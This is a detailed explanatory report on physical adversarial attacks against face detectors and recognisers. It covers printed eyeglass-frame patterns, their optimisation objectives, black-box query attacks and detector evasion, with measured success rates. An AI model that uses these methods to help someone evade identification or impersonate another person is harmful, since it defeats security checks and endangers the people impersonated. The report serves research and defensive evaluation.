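# Physical adversarial attacks on face detection and face recognition

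## How face recognition works and what a physical attack must survive

A physical adversarial attack on face recognition uses an object, a cosmetic or a light on or near a person's face to make software produce a wrong result from the camera's picture. The software may fail to detect the face, fail to identify the person, or identify them as someone else. An ordinary disguise can cause some of these errors too, but an adversarial attacker computes the pattern against a trained model, so a pair of printed eyeglass frames can change the result while leaving most of the face visible. An adversarial example is any input that someone has deliberately altered to make a trained model give a wrong output. For faces, these attacks moved from image files to worn objects in 2016 with printed eyeglass frames, which *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026), a survey of methods for concealing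 identity, treats as the founding work.

### From a photograph to a match

When a face recognition system photographs a traveller at an airport gate, its face detector runs first. The detector searches the image and returns a box around each face, with a confidence score for each box but no information about identity. The system keeps the boxes that score above a threshold. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) names the neural networks MTCNN and RetinaFace as leading detectors.

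The software next aligns the face by locating landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, then rotating, scaling and cropping the picture so that they fall in standard positions. Kilany and Mahfouz cite a rise in accuracy from 98.87% to 99.63% when the developers of FaceNet, an early neural recogniser, added alignment, which removed about two thirds of the errors. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) used five facial points and crops of 112 by 112 pixels. Its training method is the most common one in attack studies.

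A second neural network then turns the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the face. In ArcFace the list has 512 numbers, and the software scales every list to the same length, so that only its direction carries information. Each face becomes a point on a sphere in 512 dimensions. To compare two faces $a$ and $b$, the system computes the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

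$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The score is 1 when the two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. If the score reaches a threshold $\tau$, the system reports a match. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that the system's owner sets this threshold to carry out a policy. Two sites running the same network can therefore give different answers about the same pair of photographs.

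Directions come to stand for identities through training. While the network learns, it has an extra final layer with one direction for each person in the training set, and this layer turns the angle $\theta_j$ between a face and each person $j$ into a probability:

$$P(j\mid x)=\frac{e^{s\cos\theta_j}}{\sum_k e^{s\cos\theta_k}}$$

Here $s$ is a fixed scale. During training, ArcFace adds a margin of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, to the angle between a face and the correct person's direction, so the network has to bring the two closer together than plain classification would require. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, the angle started near 90 degrees and ended near 30. They then removed the final layer and kept the embedding network, which can compare people who were not in the training set.

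### Verification, search and the closed set

An airport gate performs one-to-one verification, which checks whether the traveller and her passport photograph show the same person. One-to-many search compares a face with a gallery of enrolled people and ranks them by similarity score. Because the person may not be in the gallery, *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) describes the traditional remedy, a threshold that the top-ranked identity's score must pass before the system accepts the match.

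Police searches often don't use that threshold. The system instead returns a fixed number of candidates (eight in Grother's example) regardless of their scores, and a human reviewer compares the pictures. Grother calls this investigation. To stay unrecognised, a person has to stay off the list or keep the reviewer from recognising them.

A closed-set classifier is simpler. It keeps the final layer and assigns every face, even a stranger's, to one of $N$ known people, unless its developer adds a minimum probability. Early studies, including the eyeglass work, attacked classifiers of this kind. To escape recognition, an attacker only has to make any other name more probable than the right one. Success against such a classifier is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem about a system with a gallery and a threshold, where the wrong names may all score too low to count as a match.

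Two error rates describe how a threshold performs without any attack. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above $\tau$; the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of a person with themselves that score below it. Raising the threshold lowers the first and raises the second. In a search of $N$ people, each comparison is another chance of a false match, and NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) gives the probability of at least one, the false positive identification rate, as

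$$\mathrm{FPIR}=1-(1-\mathrm{FMR})^N\approx N\cdot\mathrm{FMR}$$

where the approximation holds if $N\cdot\mathrm{FMR}$ is small. Grother works through a casino with a watchlist of 500 known cheats and a false match rate of one in a million. One search in 2,000 then raises a false alarm, and 10,000 visitors a day produce about five. The formula assumes that the search consists of $N$ separate comparisons. NIST notes that a significant minority of search algorithms work differently, and that some hold the false positive rate roughly constant as the gallery grows.

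Operators usually raise the threshold as a gallery grows, which makes it harder to pass for someone else and easier to go unrecognised. The false match rate also depends on who is being compared. Grother reports higher rates among women, people of East Asian and African origin, and the very young and the old, with large differences between algorithms. How much an impersonation attack must raise the similarity score therefore depends on the pair of people a study chose.

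Video also changes how long an attack must work. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025), in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, count a person as missed only if no part of the clip yields a match above the threshold, so a failed detection doesn't count against the algorithm if it finds and identifies the person later. Someone hiding from such a system has to succeed for as long as the camera has a usable view, while an impersonator may need to succeed only once.

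### Three goals for an attacker

| Goal | Stage under attack | Score the attacker must move | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection evasion | Detection | Confidence that a region holds a face: down, below the detector's threshold | No face reported, so nothing to recognise |
| Dodging | Embedding and comparison | Similarity to the wearer's own reference: down, below $\tau$ | Face found, owner not recognised |
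| Impersonation | Embedding and comparison | Similarity to a chosen person's reference: up, to $\tau$ or above | Face recognised as that person's |

Terminology in the literature varies more than the table suggests. *Phantom* (2026) uses "dodging" as this report does, for any attack that makes the model take the face for an unknown or incorrect person. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) describes dodging attacks as aiming "only to avoid detection", although the passage concerns recognition. Kilany and Mahfouz prefer "obfuscation" to "dodging", and Grother uses "evasion" and "spoofing".

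Which stage an attacker needs to defeat depends on the setting. A traveller whose face the detector misses at a passport gate gains nothing, because the gate stays shut, whereas someone passing a street camera may only want to go undetected. An attack that works on one stage may also fail on another. For example, a pattern that lowers a detector's confidence may leave the embedding almost unchanged.

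### How an attacker computes the pattern

Training a neural network by gradient descent means adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the output is wrong. The developer computes how the loss would change with a small change in each weight, then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. An attacker uses the same procedure to change the pixels of an image while keeping the weights fixed.

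In the standard digital version, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, set out before extending it, the attacker looks for an altered image $x'$ that makes a target class $y_t$ as probable as possible while staying within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the original $x$:

$$\max_{x'}\ \log P(y_t\mid x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_p<\epsilon$$

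The limit keeps the change hard to see. A wearable pattern generally works under another limit. It may be as bright as the printer allows, but it has to stay inside a region such as a pair of frames or a sticker. Researchers call a bounded printed area of this kind an adversarial patch. If $M$ is a mask with the value 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, and $\delta$ is the pattern, the altered image is

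$$x'=(1-M)\odot x+M\odot\delta$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker starts from some initial pattern and repeats the step

$$\delta\leftarrow\delta-\eta\,\nabla_\delta L$$

with a small step size $\eta$, resetting any pixel that leaves the printable range. The gradient $\nabla_\delta L$ gives, for every pixel of the pattern, the direction and rate at which the loss $L$ changes as that pixel changes.

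The choice of loss determines the goal. Write $f(x')$ for the embedding of the altered face, $e_{\text{own}}$ for the embedding of the wearer's reference photograph and $e_{\text{target}}$ for that of the person to impersonate. Then

$$L_{\text{dodge}}=\cos\big(f(x'),e_{\text{own}}\big),\qquad L_{\text{imp}}=-\cos\big(f(x'),e_{\text{target}}\big)$$

An attacker can minimize one loss to move the face's embedding away from its owner's, or another to move it towards the target's. Against a detector, the loss is the confidence that the region contains a face. Against a closed-set classifier, it is computed from the class probabilities.

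Suppose, with invented numbers, that the match threshold is 0.40, and a traveller's new photograph scores 0.72 against her own reference and 0.08 against a colleague's. To dodge recognition she must bring the first score below 0.40, and to impersonate the colleague she must raise the second to at least 0.40. In angles, her photograph is about 44 degrees from her own reference and 85 from the colleague's, and the threshold is at 66. Dodging therefore takes a shift of at least 22 degrees and impersonation at least 19, which are similar distances. But any direction away from her own reference works for dodging, while impersonation requires movement towards one particular point in a 512-dimensional space.

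An attack can achieve dodging without impersonation, or impersonation without dodging. If a pattern yields 0.35 against her own reference and 0.25 against the colleague's, she matches neither. If it yields 0.50 and 0.45, she could pass a one-to-one check as either woman, though a search with both in the gallery would rank her own name first. Raising the threshold from 0.40 to 0.50 makes dodging easier, because her own score has to fall by 0.22 instead of 0.32. It makes impersonation harder, because the colleague's score has to rise by 0.42 instead of 0.32.

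### What happens between the printer and the model

All of this describes a digital test, in which the attacker pastes the pattern into an image file. In a physical test, someone makes the object and wears it in front of a camera, so the pixels that reach the model differ from those the attacker computed.

A physical attack must first survive printing. Printers have limited resolution and a limited range of colours, and materials differ in how they reflect light. Athalye and colleagues found that colour accuracy varied between prints even with the same printing technology. The face then turns, tilts, changes distance from the camera, and passes through daylight and shadow, while the object bends or slips. Wei and colleagues list lens distortion, sensor noise, the reconstruction of colour from the sensor's raw values, white balance and compression as further effects inside the camera. They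 report that patterns computed without a model of these camera effects, including early adversarial patches, lose much of their success after realistic capture.

Alignment and resizing remove more of the printed pattern's detail. If a crop 112 pixels wide covers 17 centimetres of the head, each pixel covers about 1.5 millimetres, and finer detail in the print disappears. When the face is far enough away to fill only 40 pixels of the original picture, each pixel covers more than 4 millimetres, and enlarging the crop does not restore the lost detail. An object near the eyes or mouth can also disturb the landmarks used for alignment, which shifts the crop and changes the pattern's position within it.

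Recognisers tolerate many of these conditions, so a pattern has to work across the same range. Grother enrolled his own 2004 portrait in a gallery of 12 million other people and searched with later photographs. Algorithms from about 2023 returned him first, with a high score, from a picture in sunglasses; in the 2026 edition of the exercise, algorithms did so from a picture with his head turned 90 degrees. This informal demonstration used only one man's face, but it suggests that covering the eyes or looking away may not prevent recognition by itself. However, Grother also shows that both error rates rise as the head turns, and that very small images of different people can produce high scores. A wrong answer under poor conditions therefore does not prove that the pattern caused it, and a fair test needs photographs of the same person without the pattern under the same conditions.

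### Averaging over viewing conditions

The common answer to this variation is expectation over transformation, the method that Athalye and colleagues introduced. The attacker no longer computes a pattern for a single picture. He chooses a distribution $D$ of viewing conditions, each a function $t$ that turns a clean image into what the camera might deliver, and minimises the average loss over them. For a face recogniser this reads

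$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim D}\Big[L\big(f(t(x'))\big)\Big]\approx\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f(t_i(x'))\big)$$

At each step the program draws a new sample $t_1,\dots,t_n$ of rotations, distances, lighting changes, noise and colour errors, applies them to the image, and averages the resulting gradients. The original version also subtracts a penalty for visible change, again averaged over the conditions.

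Athalye and colleagues tested the method on a general object classifier rather than on faces. On 1,000 flat images, each under 1,000 simulated conditions, the classifier returned the attacker's chosen class 96.4% of the time on average. The average for 200 rendered three-dimensional objects was 83.4%, with much lower rates for some objects. They then printed two objects in colour and photographed each 100 times from varied angles. The classifier labelled a turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and a baseball as an espresso in 59. If any wrong class counts, it misclassified the turtle in 98 photographs and the baseball in 90. The same difference separates dodging, which succeeds with any error, from impersonation, which needs one particular error.

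Two printed objects are a small sample, but they showed that such attacks can survive a change of viewpoint. The method has limits that recur in the work on faces. It prepares the pattern only for the conditions included in $D$, which is always an approximation of the real ones. A pattern that works well on average can still fail every time at some angles. Covering a wider range of conditions also generally requires a stronger alteration, which is easier to notice.

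### What the attacker knows, and the check for live faces

Computing the gradient in these formulas requires the model's weights, and an attack with access to them is called white-box. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit images and read the outputs. Kilany and Mahfouz consider white-box access unlikely in practice because developers usually keep their parameters private. The attacker can instead compute the pattern on a surrogate, a model he does have, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works against a different model. Surrogates are easy to obtain. For example, Deng and colleagues publicly released their trained models and code.

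Many systems also include presentation attack detection, also called liveness checking or anti-spoofing, which tests whether the camera sees a live, undisguised face. Grother shows it as a separate component from the recogniser, which might, for example, ask the user to respond to a challenge. A pattern can produce the right embedding and still fail this test, and Wei and colleagues say that a main weakness of flat accessories is that such checks can detect them.

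## Printed eyeglass frames in the Carnegie Mellon studies

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames, photographed themselves wearing them, and checked whom a face recogniser identified. Three of the four researchers worked at Carnegie Mellon University and the fourth at the University of North Carolina. They wanted an attack that a person could actually make and wear, and that neither a bystander nor a guard watching the camera feed would notice. Glasses suited both aims because many people wear them, and a wearer whom the software misidentifies can plausibly attribute the error to chance.

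The attack was white-box, so the team could compute gradients through the whole recogniser. They started from a network that other researchers had trained to distinguish 2,622 celebrities, using about 2.6 million photographs. Those celebrities were not available to wear the glasses, and a dodging test needs a wearer the network has been trained to recognise, because a closed-set classifier always misidentifies a stranger. The team therefore kept the network's first 37 layers and trained a new final part on about 40 photographs per person. This produced two closed-set classifiers. One covered ten people (five from the laboratory and five celebrities), and the other covered 143 (140 celebrities and three of the authors). On photographs held back from training, they identified the right person 97.43% and 96.75% of the time, respectively.

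### Why a change to the whole face fails in print

The researchers first let the attacker alter any pixel of the face in an image file. Every attempt at dodging or impersonation succeeded against the 2,622-person network, and the changes averaged 1.7 per pixel, probably too faint for a person to see. They also found that printing a pattern and scanning it again introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, with a standard deviation of 38.22.

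The printing error is more than thirteen times as large as the change needed to fool the recogniser. Someone probably couldn't colour her skin that precisely, and even if she could, the recogniser would receive mostly printing error.

A physical attack needs larger changes, and the team kept them plausible by confining them to eyeglass frames, which people expect to be colourful. The frames covered about 6.5% of the 224 by 224 pixel input, or some 3,300 pixels. In tests on image files, dodging succeeded every time against all three networks. Impersonation succeeded every time against the two smaller networks and in 91.67% of attempts against the one with 2,622 people. The researchers suspected that with so many identities, the regions the network assigns to other people sometimes lie between those of the attacker and her target.

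### The 2016 objective, term by term

For a wearer who wants to pass as person $t$, the team looked for the pattern $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,t\big)+\kappa_1\,\mathrm{TV}(\delta)+\kappa_2\,\mathrm{NPS}(\delta)$$

Here $x+\delta$ is shorthand for photograph $x$ with the frames drawn on it, and the constants $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ weight the last two terms.

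The first term is the classification loss. With $f_c$ for the network's output for person $c$, it is

$$\ell(f,t)=-\log\frac{e^{f_t}}{\sum_{c}e^{f_c}}$$

which falls as the output for the target rises relative to the others. For dodging, the team put the wearer's own identity in place of $t$ and reversed the sign, so that minimising the objective pushes her own name down.

The sum runs over a set $X$ of 30 to 50 photographs of the wearer, so that the pattern doesn't depend on the expression and angle in any one photograph. To allow for the glasses slipping, the program also shifted the frames by up to three pixels and turned them by up to four degrees at each step. This is a narrow form of averaging over viewing conditions, which Athalye and colleagues generalised a year later.

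The second term is total variation, a measure of how abruptly colours change from one pixel to the next:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\delta)=\sum_{q}\sqrt{v_q^2+h_q^2}$$

The sum runs over the pixels $q$ of the frames. Here $v_q$ is the difference in value between pixel $q$ and the one below it, and $h_q$ is the difference between pixel $q$ and the one to its right. A frame of one solid colour has zero total variation. If a pixel has the value 0.2, the one below it 0.5 and the one to its right 0.6, that pixel adds $\sqrt{0.09+0.16}=0.5$ to the total. Optimising the classification loss alone tends to produce speckle, which a camera blurs away. Penalising variation pushes the pattern towards broad patches of colour, which a camera can resolve and which look more like a design.

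The third term, the non-printability score, favours colours that the printer can reproduce. To find these, the researchers printed a palette, photographed it, and reduced the more than 10,000 colours they found to a representative set $P$ of 30. The score of one pixel $\hat p$ is the product of its distances to all of them, and the frame's score is the sum over its pixels:

$$\mathrm{NPS}(\hat p)=\prod_{p\in P}|\hat p-p|$$

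If the pixel matches any colour in the set, one factor is zero, so the product is zero. A colour far from all 30 gets a high score. Even printable colours come out altered, so the team recorded how each requested colour printed, then requested the one whose printed result was closest to the computed value.

The objective does not model changes in lighting, and it accounts for head pose only through the photographs in $X$. The test that followed kept lighting and pose within narrow limits.

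### Three authors in a windowless room

The first three authors wore the frames. They stood at a fixed distance from one camera, in a room without exterior windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. Each took part in five sessions of 30 to 50 photographs. The first session, without frames, supplied the set $X$. In the other four, the author wore one pair for dodging and one for impersonation against each of the two networks. The frames were paper prints fixed to real glasses and cost about 22 cents a pair. Computing one pattern could take more than four hours on a laptop.

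The success rate is the share of one session's photographs in which the attack reached its goal. The team chose the impersonation targets at random.

| People the network knew | Wearer | Dodging | Target | Impersonation | Impersonation with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Third author | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 88% | 48% |
| 10 | Second author | 97% | First author | 88% | 75% |
| 10 | First author | 80% | Clive Owen | 16% | 0% |
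| 143 | Third author | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | Second author | 100% | Colin Powell | 16% | 0% |
| 143 | First author | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

The 80% is less favourable than it looks, because the first author did not fool the ten-person network in any dodging photograph with frames of the ordinary size. He was the only one of the ten whose training photographs showed glasses, and the authors guessed that the network had come to associate glasses with him. He needed larger frames, covering 10% of the image instead of about 6%, both to dodge recognition and to impersonate Clive Owen.

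The dodging rates also lack a control for wearing glasses. The comparison photographs, all of which the networks classified correctly, came from the session without frames, so comparing them with the attack photographs does not separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of wearing glasses. When the same group pasted ordinary-looking, non-adversarial frames onto test photographs for their 2019 study, a ten-person network named the wrong person 7.81% of the time and a 143-person network 26.87% of the time. Such errors account for part of the 97 to 100% dodging rates, but not all. The impersonation results are much less open to this objection, because ordinary frames led the networks to name a randomly chosen target in fewer than 1% of cases.

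### What a threshold did to impersonation

Up to this point, an impersonation counted as successful if the target was the network's most probable match. The researchers then added a minimum probability. They set it at 0.85 for the ten-person network, which accepted 92.31% of correct matches and did not accept any ordinary photograph as someone else. They set it at 0.90 for the larger network, which accepted 92.01% of correct matches and had a false acceptance rate of 0.4%.

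With the threshold in place, the outcome depended heavily on who was impersonating whom. The second author's rate of passing as the first author fell from 88% to 75%, and the third author's rate as Milla Jovovich fell from 88% to 48%. The two lowest rates fell from 16% to zero. The authors had remarked that one success in six might be enough against a door that allows unlimited attempts, but with the threshold, none of the same photographs would have opened it. Two of the six pairs stayed at 100%, with average target probabilities of at least 0.90, so a threshold doesn't reliably stop the attack.

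A threshold could only have raised the dodging rates, which the team counted without one.

### Two extensions that stayed in image files

The 2016 paper also describes attacks on Face++, a commercial recognition service whose internals the researchers could not see, and on a face detector. Later summaries sometimes list these alongside the worn frames, but the team did not carry out either attack physically.

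They trained a Face++ model on the photographs they had used for their own ten-person network. For each picture they submitted, the service returned the three most probable people with confidence scores. Without gradients, the team used particle swarm optimisation, a search method that keeps a set of candidate solutions and moves each one partly towards the best point it has found itself and partly towards the best point any of them has found. Here the candidates were 25 smoothly coloured pairs of frames, and the search minimised

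$$\text{rank of target}\times\frac{\text{top score}}{\text{target's score}}$$

which reaches its lowest value, 1, when the target comes first. If the target was not among the three names, the search had nothing to follow. The program then aimed at someone who did appear, in the hope that this person's region would lie nearer the target, and continued from there.

The attack succeeded in all three runs for each of the four attacker-target pairs, with averages of 25 to 134 queries. The service allowed 50,000 free queries a month, so that limit would not have stopped the search. But the model could recognize only ten people, and the experiment did not test printed frames in front of a camera.

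The team attacked the Viola-Jones face detector, then the most widely used. It passes each window of an image through a cascade of increasingly elaborate stages and discards the window as soon as one stage rejects it, so an attacker can hide a face by making it fail a single stage. Each stage adds up simple yes-or-no votes and compares the total with a threshold. These votes have no useful gradient, so the team replaced each with a smooth curve that approximates it. They then altered 20 frontal photographs to fail the first stage.

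The detector missed 19 of the 20 faces, but the changes to the images were visible, averaging 16.06 per pixel. When the researchers first added accessories digitally, such as glasses, a blond wig and a winter hat, the detector missed all 20 faces with an average change of only 3.01 per pixel. The Illinois group studied detectors built from neural networks a year later.

### A network that designs the frames

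Total variation and the non-printability score don't measure whether a pattern looks like the design of real eyeglass frames. The group tried several rules to make the patterns more realistic, such as requiring them to be symmetric or repeating, with little success. Their second study, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019), replaced the rules with examples of real frames.

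The method builds on generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other. A generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image, and a discriminator $D$ estimates whether an image is real or generated. As each improves, the other has to improve as well, and the generated images come to resemble the real ones. The Carnegie Mellon version, adversarial generative nets, adds the face recogniser $F$ as a third network. Its weights stay fixed, because the frames must fool the recogniser as it is. The generator learns to minimise

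$$\sum_{z}\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)-\kappa\sum_{z}L_F\big(x+G(z)\big)$$

The first sum falls when the discriminator takes generated frames for real ones. The second rewards frames that mislead the recogniser. For dodging, $L_F$ is the total probability of everyone else minus that of the wearer, and for impersonation it is the target's probability minus that of everyone else. Since the probabilities add up to one, these simplify to

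$$L_F^{\text{dodge}}=1-2F_{\text{own}},\qquad L_F^{\text{imp}}=2F_{\text{target}}-1$$

Training alternates between the discriminator and the generator. To update the generator, the program computes one correction that would make the frames more realistic and another that would make them better at misleading the recogniser. It scales the two to equal length and takes a weighted average, with three quarters of the weight on the second. Training stops as soon as the attack works, because longer training produced conspicuous frames.

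For the training examples, the researchers collected 26,520 pictures from web searches, kept the 8,340 that showed glasses on a white background, and transferred the colours and textures onto a single frame shape. They also moved every colour in the training data into the range their printer could reproduce, so they no longer needed a separate term for printability. The trained generator turns 25 random numbers into a frame design and can produce many different designs for the same wearer.

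The study used four recognisers, a ten-person and a 143-person version built on each of two networks. One was the celebrity network used in 2016, which the paper calls VGG and which has 268.52 million parameters. The other was OpenFace, a compact network with 3.74 million. This time the team included photographs with ordinary generated frames in the training data, to stop glasses alone from causing errors. This largely worked for VGG, where ordinary frames still led to dodging 3 to 5% of the time, but it worked less well for OpenFace, where the rates were 14% and 22%.

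In image files, the old and new methods performed about equally well, succeeding in every dodging attempt and at least 88% of impersonation attempts. A third method, which limited how far any colour could move from a solid starting colour, succeeded in only 37 to 85% of dodging attempts and at most 13% of impersonation attempts, so the frames apparently need strong colours. A difference between the old and new methods appeared only when people wore the frames.

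### The pose test

The same three authors took part, again at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows. They had previously worn 3D-printed frames with green markers, which the program used to calculate how the frames sit on the face in each pose. For each generator, the team printed the one of 48 designs that did best in image files. The participants were then filmed moving their heads up and down, left and right and in a circle, with poses spanning about 13 degrees vertically and 17 degrees horizontally. Each attack yielded about 75 video frames, and the success rate is the share of these that the recogniser misclassified in the intended way.

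Averaged over three wearers and four networks, dodging succeeded in 97% of video frames, compared with 67% for the 2016 method. Impersonation succeeded in about 70%, compared with 31%, though the twelve impersonation rates in the paper average 68%. The paper reports both differences between the methods as statistically significant.

The gap between the two methods in dodging comes almost entirely from one wearer, the first author. Against the four networks, his rates with the 2016 method were 0%, 0%, 0% and 36%, while the other two wearers averaged 95%. With the new method he reached 81 to 100%, and the others averaged 99%. He is also the person for whom the ordinary frames failed in 2016. The new method seems to have solved a hard case, but three wearers are too few to show how common such cases are.

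The 68% average for impersonation needs more caution because the team replaced targets that proved too difficult with others drawn at random. The difficulty was mostly that the generated frames had extreme colours that did not print well. The team tried between one and four targets per attack, 22 in total for the twelve reported results. If each of the ten abandoned targets counted as a complete failure, the average would be about 37%. The reported results range from 100% down to 3%, for the second author impersonating Daniel Radcliffe. The comparison with the 2016 method may also favour the new method, because it uses the final targets, chosen after the team dropped those on which the new method had failed.

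The share of video frames that passed a threshold was lower still, averaging 37% over the twelve impersonations. More than a fifth of the frames passed in eight of them, and none passed in the other four. A system that requires only one frame above the threshold would still have accepted most of these impersonations.

### Lighting and the angle of the head

In a second test the wearers kept still while the light changed. A dimmable lamp at 45 degrees varied the light from about 110 to 850 lux, roughly the range from a dim corridor to a bright shop. The researchers had trained the frames using a model of how the printed colours change with brightness. Dodging succeeded 96% of the time and impersonation 61%. When the first author repeated his dodging attempts with frames trained without the brightness model, his average success rate fell from 88% to 40%. That comparison involves only one person,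 and the statistical evidence for it is marginal ($p=0.06$). The 2016 frames did so badly in informal trials under changing light that the team did not measure their success rate.

Sharif and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to all the photographs from the 2019 physical tests to estimate how each factor changed the odds of a successful attack. Brightness made no significant difference once the training had allowed for it, but head angle did. Against the VGG networks, each degree away from the frontal view, whether up, down or sideways, multiplied the odds of success by 0.94, so at ten degrees they were about half. Against OpenFace, looking up or down made success more likely. A higher non-printability score still predicted failure, with the odds of success at the highest observed score about a third of those at the lowest.

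These tests covered more conditions than the 2016 tests, but they varied pose and lighting separately, kept the distance fixed, and did not include heads turned far to the side. When someone walks past a street camera, pose, lighting and distance all change at once.

### One pair for many people, and one network's frames against another

The first frames were each designed for one person. To find out whether different people could use the same pair, the researchers trained generators on photographs of many people, grouping similar faces in tens because a single generator for everyone produced garish designs. After training on 100 people, a set of ten pairs let 92% of people outside the training set evade the 143-person VGG network and 94% evade its OpenFace counterpart. Five pairs computed from only five people worked for more than half. These figures count a person if at least one pair in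 the set worked for them. The researchers tested the shared frames only in image files, using one photograph per person, and nobody wore them.

The group also tried an attack detector, an additional network that examines the recogniser's internal signals for tampering. It had separated altered from unaltered images without error on faces it had not seen in training. The researchers then required the generator to fool the detector as well. Dodging still succeeded every time, and impersonation succeeded in 100% of attempts against the small VGG network and 90% against the large one. This was again a digital test, and it assumed that the attacker has the detector's weights. Training the recogniser on altered images also gave limited protection, with accuracy staying below 40% against strong versions of the 2016 attack in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*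 (2019).

Frames made for one network were much less reliable against the other, and they transferred better from VGG to OpenFace than from OpenFace to VGG. In image files, 63% of dodging attacks computed on the ten-person VGG network also worked on the ten-person OpenFace network, and 88% transferred between the 143-person versions. From OpenFace to VGG, the rates were 10% and 12%. In photographs of people wearing the frames, the rates were 44% and 52% from VGG to OpenFace, and 28% and 20% from OpenFace to VGG. The OpenFace networks already misidentified 14% and 22% of people in ordinary frames, which probably explains part of their apparent susceptibility. The group did not design the frames to transfer and reports no transfer rates for impersonation.

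### Whether people notice

In the 2016 paper, the researchers relied on their own judgment that the frames were inconspicuous, and conceded that only a study with human subjects could settle the question. For the 2019 paper, they recruited 301 people in the United States, showed each person 30 frame designs, half of them attacks, and asked which were real and which an algorithm had made.

Participants judged 61% of the real eyeglass designs to be real, compared with 47% of those made by the new method. Among designs made for wearing, they judged 45% of the new method's designs to be real and 34% of the 2016 method's. The best 14% of the new wearable designs were judged real as often as the better half of the real designs. The rate was 43% for designs that also had to fool the attack detector, compared with 49% for those that did not, and 38% for frames meant for many people.

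The study compared flat pictures of patterns in one fixed shape. Participants knew that some were artificial and, unlike a passer-by, were looking for them. However, they never saw a paper print glued to a plastic frame on someone's face, which is what a guard would see.

### Later frames and newer recognisers

Later work revised parts of the method. Wei and colleagues describe one group that used grey patterns on glasses or skin and modelled the colour errors that printing and photography introduce. Another group relaxed the smoothness term, applying it only later in the computation so that the search converges better. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) also lists a version for near-infrared cameras and an attack that combines patterned glasses with faint noise over the rest of the face. Nobody can wear that noise, which is the problem that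 led to the use of frames.

According to the same survey, which cites later experiments with patches on hats, the 2016 frames are ineffective against state-of-the-art recognisers. Those recognisers compare embeddings, whereas both Carnegie Mellon studies attacked classifiers, which covered at most 143 people in the tests where someone wore the frames. In its own experiments, the group never tested the 2019 method against recognisers that compare embeddings.

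In *On Brightness Agnostic Adversarial Examples Against Face Recognition Systems*, Singh, Momiyama and colleagues (2021) attacked four embedding networks, all trained with the ArcFace loss. They focused on uneven brightness, so at each step their program brightens or darkens the patterned area and a random rectangle of the picture by different amounts. Strong changes at the start make the search unstable, so the program begins with none and increases them as the attack improves, an approach known as curriculum learning.

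With glasses drawn on image files and simulated changes of brightness, impersonation succeeded 45 to 60% of the time, depending on the network, compared with 29 to 44% for a plain attack. Dodging succeeded 53 to 78% of the time, compared with 42 to 63% for the plain attack. On networks other than the one used to compute the pattern, impersonation dropped to between 8 and 21%, hardly better than the plain attack, and dodging to between 13 and 45%. White-box frames can therefore still mislead this newer type of recogniser. The success rates were lower than those against the Carnegie Mellon classifiers in image files, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

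For the physical test, Singh and colleagues printed the altered portraits at nine brightness levels and photographed the prints from several angles. They report that their method's average success rate with glasses was 39.96% better than the plain attack's, but they don't give the rates. The glasses were part of the printed portrait, so the test did not involve a live, moving person wearing frames.

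## The University of Illinois attack on a face detector

Printed eyeglass frames mislead the recogniser after the detector has found the face. In December 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, three researchers at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, attacked the detector itself in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They computed a pattern covering a whole face, and a neural-network detector then missed that face in 19 of 20 frames from a video they had held back. They added the face patterns to video frames digitally and never printed one. They did print altered stop signs, the subject of most of the paper, and inferred that similar conclusions apply to faces.

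### Why a detector is harder to fool than a classifier

A detector labels many regions of a scene, so an attacker who wants to hide a face has to lower the score of every region that covers it, whereas an attack on a classifier only has to change one label. *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) describes the two stages of Faster R-CNN, the type of detector used in the Illinois face tests. The first stage proposes boxes that may contain an object of any kind, and the second classifies each box and adjusts its edges. YOLO, another common detector, divides the picture into a grid and predicts boxes and labels for all the cells in one pass. Both detectors then apply non-maximum suppression, which discards a box that overlaps too much with a higher-scoring one.

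Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) point out in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* that the number of possible boxes in a picture grows with the square of the number of pixels. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has about 25 million. When the team attacked only the boxes that Faster R-CNN proposed for the original picture, about 300 on average, the network could propose different boxes for the altered picture and still classify them correctly. The team therefore loosened the suppression step to keep about 3,000 boxes per picture. Most boxes that might contain an object were then within a few pixels of an attacked box, and the errors spread to the new boxes.

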